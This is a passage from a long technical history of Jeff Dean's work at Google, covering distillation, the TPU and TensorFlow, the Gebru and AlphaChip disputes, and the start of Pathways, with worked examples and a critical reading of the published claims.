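Large networks take a lot of computation to run, even after training. Distillation transfers much of what a large network has learned to a smaller one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version from 2006. A note in the paper marks Hinton and Vinyals as equal contributors, which suggests that Dean contributed less.

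The small network learns from the large one's probabilities for every possible answer, not only from the correct label. A network that recognises a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much tinier one, and the difference reveals which things it treats as similar. To make such differences easier to learn from, the method flattens the probabilities with a number called the temperature, *T*. If the network's raw score for answer *i* is zᵢ, then:

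probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all answers j

With hypothetical scores of 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The small network trains at the same high temperature and uses *T* = 1 afterward. Training usually also includes the correct labels, with a lower weight.

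On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. Distillation reduced the smaller network's errors to 74. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network produced for images of other digits.

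They also distilled ten speech networks into a single network the size of one of them. A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, the ten together 61.1% and the distilled one 60.8%. The benefit to users was smaller, since the share of wrong words fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. Distillation also reduced the need for data. With 3% of the training examples, normal training reached 44.5% accuracy and distillation 57.0%.

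In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean explained where the idea came from. The team had trained dozens of specialist networks for particular kinds of image, such as mammals or indoor scenes, and wanted to compress them into one network that was practical to run. In the 2015 paper, 61 specialists raised accuracy on an internal Google image collection from 25.0% to 26.1%, but Hinton and colleagues hadn't yet managed to distil them back into a single network.

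Google now mostly distils one very large model into a smaller one. Dean told Latent Space in February 2026 that Google uses this method for Flash, the faster and cheaper version of Gemini. He said that for several generations, each new Flash had matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model.

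## The TPU chip and TensorFlow, from 2013

By 2013 Google's neural networks recognised speech so well that the company had to plan for heavy use. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a projection from that year that Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech networks on ordinary processors if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google responded by designing its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

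Dean usually gets credit for the projection, although Jouppi and colleagues don't say who made it. In *LIVE*, Sequoia Capital's recording of a 2025 conference, he said he "helped bootstrap the TPU program in 2013" because Google would clearly need a lot of computing for inference, which means running a network after it has been trained.

### The three-minute estimate

Three minutes is 1/480 of a day. If one machine can just keep up with one speaker, it can serve 480 such users, provided they spread their calls evenly over the day. The number of machines Google needs is therefore:

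machines = users × (3 / 1,440) × peak factor / speakers one machine can handle at once

The peak factor allows for people talking more at some hours than at others. Jouppi and colleagues give the three minutes and the result, but not the number of users, the computing needed for each second of speech, the peak factor or the size of Google's fleet. With a hypothetical 100 million users, the answer varies widely:

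| Speakers per machine | Machines, even demand | Machines, peak three times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208,000 | 625,000 |
| 4 | 52,000 | 156,000 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 63,000 |

Google's own versions of the result differ too. Its 2017 conference slides, also called *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a figure of two to three times the whole fleet. The projection is best read as a rough warning that a single feature would have needed about as many machines as everything else Google did, and a factor of two or three made little difference to that warning.

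Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but always decided against them, because the few programs that could use them could run at almost no cost on spare machines in its data centres. As Jouppi and colleagues put it, "it's hard to improve on free". The computing projected for speech was far more than the spare machines could handle. Google bought GPUs for training and rushed to build a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. The team first tried FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire after manufacture, but found them no faster than GPUs. It then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, and the chip was in use by 2015.

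### Small numbers

Programs usually train networks with floating-point numbers, which cover a huge range of sizes and take 16 or 32 bits each. Inference can mostly manage with 8-bit whole numbers. To convert a network, software picks a scale and rounds. If all values lie between −1 and 1, for example, it can multiply them by 127:

- A weight of 0.503 becomes 64, and an input of 0.25 becomes 32.
- The chip multiplies 64 by 32 and gets 2,048.
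- Dividing by 127 × 127 gives 0.1270. The exact answer is 0.1258.

The error is about 1%. A network adds up hundreds of such products, and the errors partly cancel. In return, an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. An 8-bit addition can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area, so many more arithmetic units fit on one chip.

### A grid that data flows through

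The main part of the first TPU is a 256-by-256 grid of cells. In each step, a cell can do two operations: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. With 65,536 cells and 700 million steps a second, the chip can do at most about 92 trillion operations a second.

Supplying so many cells with numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. A chip moves a bit by charging or discharging a wire, which takes more energy when the wire is longer, and the wires from a large memory are much longer than those inside a multiplier. Dean told the 2025 audience that moving a number from on-chip memory to the arithmetic units takes a tiny amount of energy, but "way more than the actual operation costs you".

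The grid reduces this cost by using each number many times after reading it once. A grid of two by two cells shows how. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right and totals move down:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (input 5) | weight 2 | weight 3 |
| Row 2 (input 6) | weight 4 | weight 1 |

1. The 5 enters the top-left cell, which calculates 5 × 2 = 10. It passes the 10 down and the 5 to the right.
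2. The 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which calculates 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 10 from above and sends out 34, the result for column A. At the same time the top-right cell calculates 5 × 3 = 15.
3. The 6 reaches the bottom-right cell, which calculates 6 × 1 = 6, adds the 15 and sends out 21, the result for column B.

The chip read each input once and used it twice. In the real grid, it uses each input 256 times. If reading a number took ten times the energy of a multiplication, a multiplication with its own read would use 11 units of energy, and one that shared the read with 255 others would use about 1.04. New inputs follow directly behind the old ones, so all the cells can work at once. Engineers call this design a systolic array, after the rhythm of a heartbeat. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson had described the idea by 1980.

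The chip also had to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which could deliver 34 billion of them a second, while the grid could do about 46 trillion multiplications in that time. To keep the grid fully busy, the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times before replacing it. In the most common type of network at Google, each example uses each weight once, so the number of uses equals the batch size, the number of examples the chip processes together. One such network ran in batches of 200, which limited it to 15% of the chip's peak speed, and it reached 13%. An image network, which applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, reached 93%.

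The TPU was otherwise very simple. It had only about a dozen instructions, which it received from the server it was plugged into, and its control circuits took up 2% of the chip.

### The 2017 measurements

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Intel's Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was also using in 2015. They ran six networks that made up 95% of the TPU's work in Google's data centres, among them parts of search ranking and translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These are the speeds per chip, with Haswell as 1:

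| Network | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Sequence 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Sequence 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Image 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Image 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, all equal (geometric mean) | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average, weighted by use at Google | 1.9 | 29.2 |

According to the paper's summary, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than "its contemporary GPU or CPU". The figure of 30 applies only to the Intel CPU. Compared with the GPU, the TPU was 13 or 15 times faster, depending on which of two averages is used. On the second sequence network, of a type then used for language, the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

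The summary also reports 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. This figure leaves out the power of the server that the TPU needs in order to run:

| TPU's work per watt, compared with | Haswell | K80 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the host server's power | 41 to 83 times | 25 to 29 times |
| With the host server's power | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |

Google had a reason to use the higher figures, since it was deciding whether to add chips to servers it would own anyway. The lower figures would have applied to a company that had to pay for the whole machine. Google didn't publish what it paid for any of the chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in for cost.

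### How fair the comparison was

The comparison put the Intel processor at a disadvantage because the TPU worked with 8-bit numbers, while the researchers ran the Intel programs in floating point. They had written 8-bit Intel code for only one of the six networks, which then ran about 3.5 times faster. They calculated that if the other five had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41 to 83 times down to 12 to 24 times. By the same arithmetic, its speed advantage would have been about four to eight times.

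The K80 was the GPU that researchers commonly used in 2015, but Nvidia was improving its chips quickly. By the time of the paper, it sold the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the TPU's peak, and was rated at 250 watts, compared with the TPU's 75. By those ratings, the TPU could do about 6.5 times as many operations per watt. Jouppi and colleagues answered that the P40 hadn't been available in early 2015, and that a TPU with the K80's faster memory would have been about three times as fast.

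The time limit on responses mattered as well. For one network, the developers needed 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches are more efficient but slower to finish, so the limit forced the other two chips to use small ones:

| Chip | Answers per second within about 7 ms | Answers per second with a looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Haswell | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| K80 | 13,461 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 |

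The TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU under Google's response-time limit and about eight times as fast under a looser one. Google needed the stricter limit because earlier research had shown that people use a service less when it responds even slightly more slowly. The TPU's designers left out many features of CPUs and GPUs that speed up the average request but make the time for each request less predictable.

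The paper is therefore good evidence that Google made the right choice in 2013, but weaker evidence of how much better such a chip is in general, because Google picked the programs, the rules and the year for the comparison. If Intel's Haswell had run 8-bit code and the comparison had included the host's power, the TPU's advantage per watt would have been roughly five to ten times, which is still large for a first chip built in a hurry.

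### Who designed the TPU

Norman Jouppi was the senior architect of the whole project, so his colleagues made him lead author of the paper. It has more than 70 authors, and all but David Patterson, who joined in 2016, worked on the chip. The first four, Jouppi, Cliff Young, Nishant Patil and Patterson, did most of the evaluation, and the rest, including Dean, are listed alphabetically. The acknowledgments credit Luiz Barroso and James Laudon with helping to start the project, so Dean's word "helped" is accurate. His part was to see the need for the chip and argue for it, and nothing in the paper suggests that he designed its circuits.

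Custom chips for neural networks existed long before the TPU. Starting in 1995, researchers used 25 workstations with a neural network chip called SPERT-II for speech recognition. Google's advantage was having enough users to keep thousands of such chips busy.

The second TPU could also train networks. Google then built systems in which many of the chips worked on one model. Dean (2019) made the case for specialised hardware to chip designers in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, a paper accompanying a keynote at their main conference.

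### TensorFlow's graph

Most of Google's product teams wrote their neural networks in TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief. The same TensorFlow program could run on a CPU, a GPU or a TPU, so the teams could use the TPU without hand-writing programs for it.

DistBelief had been fast but hard to change. According to *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), a researcher who wanted to try a new training method had to rewrite part of DistBelief's parameter server in C++. Most researchers preferred Python. Even momentum, a common method that keeps a weight moving in the direction of its recent changes, had required such a rewrite.

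In TensorFlow the programmer describes the whole calculation as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each connection carries a tensor, which is an array of numbers. Nodes called variables store the weights from one step to the next. The training method is also part of the graph, so researchers can change it without modifying the underlying system.

The network with a single weight *w* of 3, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10 makes a graph of four nodes. TensorFlow first calculates the values from top to bottom. It then works out the slopes from bottom to top, where each slope shows how fast the error changes with that node's value:

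| Node | Calculation | Value | Slope of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable *w* | | 3 | −8 × 2 = −16 |
| Multiply | 3 × 2 | 6 | −8 |
| Subtract | 6 − 10 | −4 | 2 × (−4) = −8 |
| Square | (−4)² | 16 | 1 |

Each operation has a known rule for its slope. Squaring multiplies the slope by twice the input, subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by 2 doubles it. TensorFlow adds the nodes for these calculations itself, so the programmer writes only the forward part. If a weight affects the error along several paths, TensorFlow adds up the contributions from each path. A final node changes *w* to 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, as in the earlier calculation by hand.

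TensorFlow also decides where each operation runs. Suppose the programmer wants *w* on one machine and the arithmetic on a GPU in another. TensorFlow cuts the graph between Variable and Multiply and puts a "send" node on one side and a "receive" node on the other. It does the same for the slope on its way back. An operation that changes a weight must be on the same device as the weight. Before each run, TensorFlow drops any nodes it doesn't need. To make only a prediction on a phone, it runs Multiply and skips the rest, so developers can use one graph for both training and inference.

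TensorFlow's developers also reconsidered DistBelief's asynchronous training. With GPUs, training needed only a few hundred machines, so it became practical for the machines to wait for one another. Abadi and colleagues added spare workers and used whichever updates arrived first, which raised training speed by up to 15%. They likened the spare workers to MapReduce's backup tasks, although the spare workers run from the start.

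The 2016 TensorFlow paper lists its 22 authors alphabetically and doesn't show who designed which part. They include Dean, Ghemawat and Josh Levenberg, who had worked on MapReduce.

### The open-source release

Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which let anyone use and change the code, including in commercial products. In the white paper *TensorFlow*, dated the same day, Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) reported that teams had already used the software in more than a dozen fields, including robotics and drug discovery.

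Google had not released MapReduce's code, so outsiders had learned Hadoop instead. It did release TensorFlow's code, and students and other companies learned the tool that Google's engineers used. Outside programmers also contributed code, and by mid-2016 they had adapted TensorFlow to more types of machine. The release later helped Google's hardware business, because customers could move TensorFlow programs to a TPU with few changes.

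In one independent test cited in the 2016 paper, TensorFlow trained four image networks at almost the same speed as Torch, an older free system. Soumith Chintala, who ran the test, later helped create PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival.

### Why researchers moved to PyTorch and JAX

Facebook released that rival, PyTorch, in early 2017. It calculates slopes automatically, as TensorFlow does, but runs each line of a program immediately instead of building the graph first.

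The difference matters most when something goes wrong or when a network doesn't always perform the same operations. In early TensorFlow, a line such as "multiply *w* by 2" created a node that would compute the number later, so printing the result showed a description of the node. A choice between two branches needed special nodes called Switch and Merge, and the branch not taken passed a "dead" value through the graph. In PyTorch, the same program prints 6 and uses Python's ordinary "if". PyTorch records the operations as they happen, then works backward through the record to find the slopes.

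TensorFlow's approach suited a company like Google because software that has the whole graph in advance can rearrange it, split it over many machines and run it on phones without Python. Researchers who try many ideas and discard most of them gain little from this, and they lose time whenever an error appears far from the line that caused it. Google made immediate execution the default in TensorFlow 2 in 2019, but by then many researchers had switched to other frameworks.

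Google's own teams also moved, to JAX, a Python library that Google researchers had released in 2018. JAX turns ordinary mathematical functions into other functions. For example, from (2*w* − 10)², the error in the example above, it can produce the slope, 8*w* − 40, which again gives −16 when *w* is 3. A compiler called XLA can then translate the result for TPUs. This lets users write in a style close to ordinary Python and still get much of the advance planning that a graph allows.

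Dean said in 2025, "We primarily use JAX in house." He said it lets a researcher write one Python program, test it on a few chips, and then change a single number to run it on thousands. This also depends on Pathways, Google's system for coordinating many chips.

By November 2026, Google Cloud's product page for the chips, *Tensor Processing Units*, promoted JAX and PyTorch and left TensorFlow off its list of recommended software. The page mentioned TensorFlow only in an answer to a common question, as one of three supported systems. Google was no longer using TensorFlow, its own best-known AI software, to sell the chips to new customers, though companies can keep older TensorFlow programs running for years.

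PyTorch's popularity had become a problem for the TPU. In 2025 an audience member told Dean that many people found Nvidia's software easier to use than Google's. Dean agreed that "the experience can be improved". Google now offers TorchTPU, free software that lets customers run PyTorch programs on TPUs without learning a new system.

### TPUs in late 2026

The newest TPU that any customer could order in mid-November 2026 was the seventh generation, Ironwood. Google connects up to 9,216 of these chips in a pod, and a full pod has a peak of 42.5 billion billion operations a second. That is about 4.6 million billion per chip, or 50 times the first TPU's peak, although Ironwood's figure is for floating-point arithmetic.

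The eighth generation has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), which Vahdat introduced in April 2026 in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added a version for confidential data and a larger inference system. Google Cloud still listed all four as "coming soon" that month.

A single eighth-generation TPU is slower than its competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the 8t can do 12.6 million billion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, compared with 35 million billion for Nvidia's newest chip and 40 million billion for AMD's. The 8t's memory delivers data less than a third as fast as Nvidia's and slightly more slowly than Ironwood's. Slow memory was also the first TPU's main weakness. But large customers buy thousands of connected chips, and for them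 the price, the power bill and the network can matter more than the speed of one chip. Google says the 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar than earlier TPUs for large language models.

For years outsiders could use TPUs only by renting time in Google's data centres. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google had begun to sell the hardware by July 2026. TPUs also run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

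The most important buyer may be Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. It is a main buyer of TPUs for use outside Google's cloud, according to 정 (2026) in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* that about $400 billion of the computing commitments in Anthropic's IPO filing involve TPUs. OpenAI, another competitor, said in the same week of October that it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them.

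Google hasn't yet earned most of the money committed for future spending, but the TPU business was already large enough to affect its results. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Morgan Stanley expected direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027, about two-thirds of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue.

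## Head of Google's AI research, 2018 to 2022: the post and two disputes

Google merged its search and AI divisions under John Giannandrea in February 2016, according to BusinessTech's *Google announces management shake up* (2018), and separated them again on 2 April 2018. Ben Gomes took over search and Dean took over AI. Engadget (2018) reported that Giannandrea wanted to be more hands-on with technology. Two days later, Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter* that Giannandrea was leaving to run Apple's AI strategy.

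Dean continued to lead Google Brain and took over the rest of the company's AI division. Healthcare Innovation's *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company’s AI chief* presented the change as a sign that Google wanted AI in more of its products. The post didn't include search or DeepMind, which was still a separate lab. Dean directed about 3,000 people in 2018 and later said he had led about 4,400.

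Employees in his division also needed its approval before they could publish papers. That approval became an issue in both disputes during his time in the post.

### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and four Google colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with two outside researchers, one of them the linguist Emily Bender, according to BloombergQuint. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings likely words together without reference to meaning. They warned that large language models use a lot of energy and money, absorb racist and sexist language from training text too vast to check, and can mislead people with fluent prose. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

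According to Dean, the authors submitted the paper for internal review one day before the conference deadline instead of the standard two weeks (Columbia Journalism Review quotes his email). The reviewers then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean's main scientific complaint was that it ignored research showing engineers had already reduced some of the problems (Fortune, 2020). Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it.

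Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including being told who had asked for the retraction. She also emailed colleagues, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them, and to think about pressure from outside the company. Platformer published that email and Dean's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Dean's division, replied that Google couldn't meet the conditions and accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru lost access to her work email while she was still on holiday.

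On 3 December 2020 Dean wrote to the research staff: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru said that Google had fired her over the email to colleagues. By her account in MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday. Dean's summary, quoted by VentureBeat, partly supports her, since he wrote that without the changes she would leave and "work on an end date". So she had threatened to resign, but Google chose to end her employment at once.

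The reasons for rejecting the paper are harder to judge. Gebru's team replied that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly and in a discriminatory way, and other critics pointed out that the paper concerned a technology central to Google's business. The authors could have added any missing references, so it is unclear why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021, though their acceptance doesn't settle whether its discussion of energy was up to date.

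### The energy used in training

Dean researched the energy question himself. The Stochastic Parrots paper had repeated a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues that one automated search for a better language network had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and seven co-authors, several of them at Google, estimated that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

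They gave two causes for the error. Strubell's team had assumed average data centres and ordinary GPUs, but Google had used TPUs in an efficient data centre, which accounts for a factor of about five. The team had also assumed that the search trained full-size networks, but the search had tried out candidates on a much smaller task, which accounts for a factor of about 19. Outsiders couldn't easily have known either fact. In a 2022 paper, Patterson, Dean and others predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink.

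The correction is strong evidence against that one estimate, but it came four months after Dean's email, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it.

### The protests and the changes to review

By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Gebru. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) later reported more than 4,500 signatories, including people outside Google. On 16 December a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands. They wanted Kacholia out of their reporting chain and wrote that they had "lost trust in her as a leader", according to Fortune (2020).

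Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, leaving the company without either of the people who had led its ethical AI team. Mitchell had protested against Gebru's treatment. Google told Fortune (2021) that Mitchell had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems, violating its code of conduct and security rules.

The same day, Google concluded an internal investigation into Gebru's exit and announced changes, and Dean acknowledged that the company should have handled her exit differently. He also presented a plan to clarify Google's process for approving papers, which by then had too many overlapping parts, NDTV reported. A day earlier Google had put Marian Croak, an experienced engineering executive, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI.

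### How the chip-layout method works

The second dispute was about a technical claim that Dean had helped make. He is the last of 20 authors on *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), a *Nature* paper on arranging the parts of a chip by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

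Engineers divide a chip such as the TPU into dozens of blocks. Each block contains up to a few hundred large components, called macros, which are mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells. A good layout keeps the wires short and leaves room for all of them. The method works on one block at a time:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and lays a grid over the block, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns.
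2. A neural network chooses a grid square for the largest macro, then for the next largest, and so on. It can't choose squares that are already too full.
3. When all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
4. The network receives a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely next time.

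The reward is zero until the last macro is down. Then it is:

reward = −(wire length) − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ are fixed weights. Wire length is estimated as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the connected parts. For parts at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the estimate is (4 − 1) + (6 − 1) = 8.

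The method needs estimates because commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and the network has to be trained on tens of thousands. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take 82 years.

The network can train on other blocks before it starts on a new one. For the main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks, then for up to six hours on each new block.

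### What the *Nature* paper reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts for five TPU blocks with those that Google's engineers had made over several months for the previous TPU. Signals that arrive late limit a chip's speed, so they reported the worst single delay and the sum of all delays, along with other measures:

| Measure | Blocks on which the method beat the engineers | Range of differences |
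|---|---|---|
| Worst delay | 5 of 5 | 10% to 39% lower |
| Total delay | 2 of 5 | 96% lower to 11 times as high |
| Area | 4 of 5 | 16% lower to 0.1% higher |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 12% lower to 2% higher |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 6% lower to 0.3% higher |

The paper's description of the method's layouts as "superior or comparable" to human work is fair for most of these measures, but not for total delay. The method also beat RePlAce, an academic layout program, whose layouts for three of the five blocks were unusable. But five blocks is a small sample, and Google kept the designs secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

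### The critics' tests

The first challenge came from a group of Google researchers and outside co-authors, who compared the method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and, to avoid getting stuck, some changes that make the layout worse, though it accepts fewer of these over time. The group found that a well-built version of annealing usually beat the neural network in less time. Google refused to let them publish. It also dismissed a researcher who had alleged fraud in the *Nature* work, and he sued under California's whistleblower law.

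Five researchers at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the missing parts of the method and tested it on public chip designs. In their tests, published in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), annealing and commercial software both did better than Google's program. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist who had worked on the internal Google study, combined both sets of tests in *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). In the journal version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), he concluded that the *Nature* paper hadn't improved on existing methods and accused its authors of cherry-picking and misreporting.

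### Dean's reply and *Nature*'s review

Dean and the two lead authors, Goldie and Mirhoseini, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that the San Diego team had skipped the practice stage, which they compared to evaluating a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. On one public design, a network without practice had needed 48 hours to approach the result a practised one produced in six. They also said the team had used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect training examples, stopped training too early, and tested designs for older manufacturing methods.

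They also had evidence in the method's favor from a blind test in May 2020. Google's engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. The method beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, tied on three and lost on four. It beat another on 15, tied on four and lost on one. Google then used the method's layouts for 10 blocks in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Markov had suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts out of loyalty to its own research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd for a project worth billions, and wrote that the TPU team had taken a long time to trust the method.

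Most of the participants had a stake in the dispute. Dean and his co-authors were defending their own *Nature* paper, in which they claimed to beat RePlAce, a program that Andrew Kahng of the San Diego team had helped write. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Markov hadn't disclosed his part in the internal study or his job at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

*Nature* warned readers on 20 September 2023 that critics had questioned the results. The next day it withdrew an admiring commentary that Kahng had written in 2021 (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The message was private and one side chose to publish it, but the journal did let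 the paper stand. Markov thought the addendum addressed none of the major concerns and only added results for one more secret block.

Google DeepMind published *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* alongside the addendum. It announced the release of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which allowed outsiders to test the objection about pre-training.

### The 2025 retest

The San Diego team did so in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the network Google had already trained, trained it for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested, and raised the number of processes collecting training data to 256. They also added chip designs for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, close to what Google uses.

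Across three designs in three manufacturing technologies, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better score on AlphaChip's own reward in six. AlphaChip had the lower total delay in most cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat it in five of six cases. One of those designs, a four-core processor in the 7-nanometre process, gave these results:

| Method | Wire length | Total delay | Computing used (processor-hours) |
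|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | About 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | About 780 |
| Commercial software | 6.1 m | 240 ns | About 5 |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

The retest also casts doubt on the delay figures in the *Nature* paper. When the team trained the network nine times on one design, total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The reward doesn't measure delay, and a layout's reward was almost unrelated to its final delay. With that much chance variation, results from five blocks aren't enough to show that a method makes chips faster.

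Some of the findings favoured Google. With prior practice, the method worked on the largest test, which had 532 macros and on which training from scratch had failed. The new version also did just as well without starting positions from commercial software, which weakened an earlier charge that the method secretly depended on them. The team was testing the 2021 claims, so it deliberately left out a newer placement program that Google now recommends. Google's current system may therefore be better than the one the team measured.

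The retest is strong evidence that the published method is no better than good older ones on public designs. It doesn't measure how the method performs on Google's own blocks. The best evidence for that is the 2020 blind test, but Google hasn't released the data. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and didn't get them. The retest's disappointing results don't prove fraud either. According to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote, the dismissed researcher told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Markov points to the detailed allegations in the researcher's lawsuit, which were also made under oath.

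### Dean as a manager

In both disputes, Google stopped its own employees from publishing criticism of work that mattered to Dean's division, and gave poor science as the reason. That reason had some support in the chip case, where, according to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the critics' experiments did not support their claims, and another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results. But the San Diego tests later supported the critics' main finding, that annealing does better.

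Dean's position was most awkward there because he was both the senior author of the disputed paper and the head of Google's AI research. The committee, which Goldie and colleagues call independent, was Google's own. It made its decision in February 2022, a year after Dean had promised a clearer approval process. There is no public evidence that he influenced the decision.

Dean defended both decisions under his own name. Within three months he conceded that Google had handled Gebru's exit badly, though the company maintained that she had resigned. Kacholia sent the message that ended Gebru's employment, and it remains unclear how much of the decision was Kacholia's and how much was Dean's. Dean ran the division until he became chief scientist in April 2023.

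## Pathways, PaLM and Gemini, 2021 to mid-2026

In October 2021, while Dean was still running Google's AI research, he proposed a new kind of AI model called Pathways, a single neural network that could do a huge number of different tasks. The following March, he and 15 colleagues published a paper about software also called Pathways, which coordinates one computation over thousands of chips and can train many kinds of network. The two are easy to confuse because Google used the software to train the Pathways Language Model, or PaLM, which lacked one of the main features of the proposed model.

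### The 2021 proposal

In Google's *Introducing Pathways*, Dean objected that engineers usually trained each AI model from scratch to do one thing, which left Google with thousands of models for thousands of tasks. He wanted one model that could learn a new task by building on what it already knew. For example, learning to estimate the height of land from aerial photographs might help it predict where flood water would flow.

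Most models also handled only one kind of input, such as text or images. Dean wanted a model to produce the same internal response to the written word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running.

His last complaint was that most models were dense, meaning they used all of their weights for every calculation, however easy the task. A sparse model uses only the parts it needs. Dean said that two sparse models Google had already built, GShard and Switch Transformer, used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size.

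### How a sparse model works

Dean had helped develop the main technique four years earlier. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed a layer of many small networks, called experts, inside a larger network. Another small network, the gate, chooses a few experts for each word of a text and decides how much each one counts:

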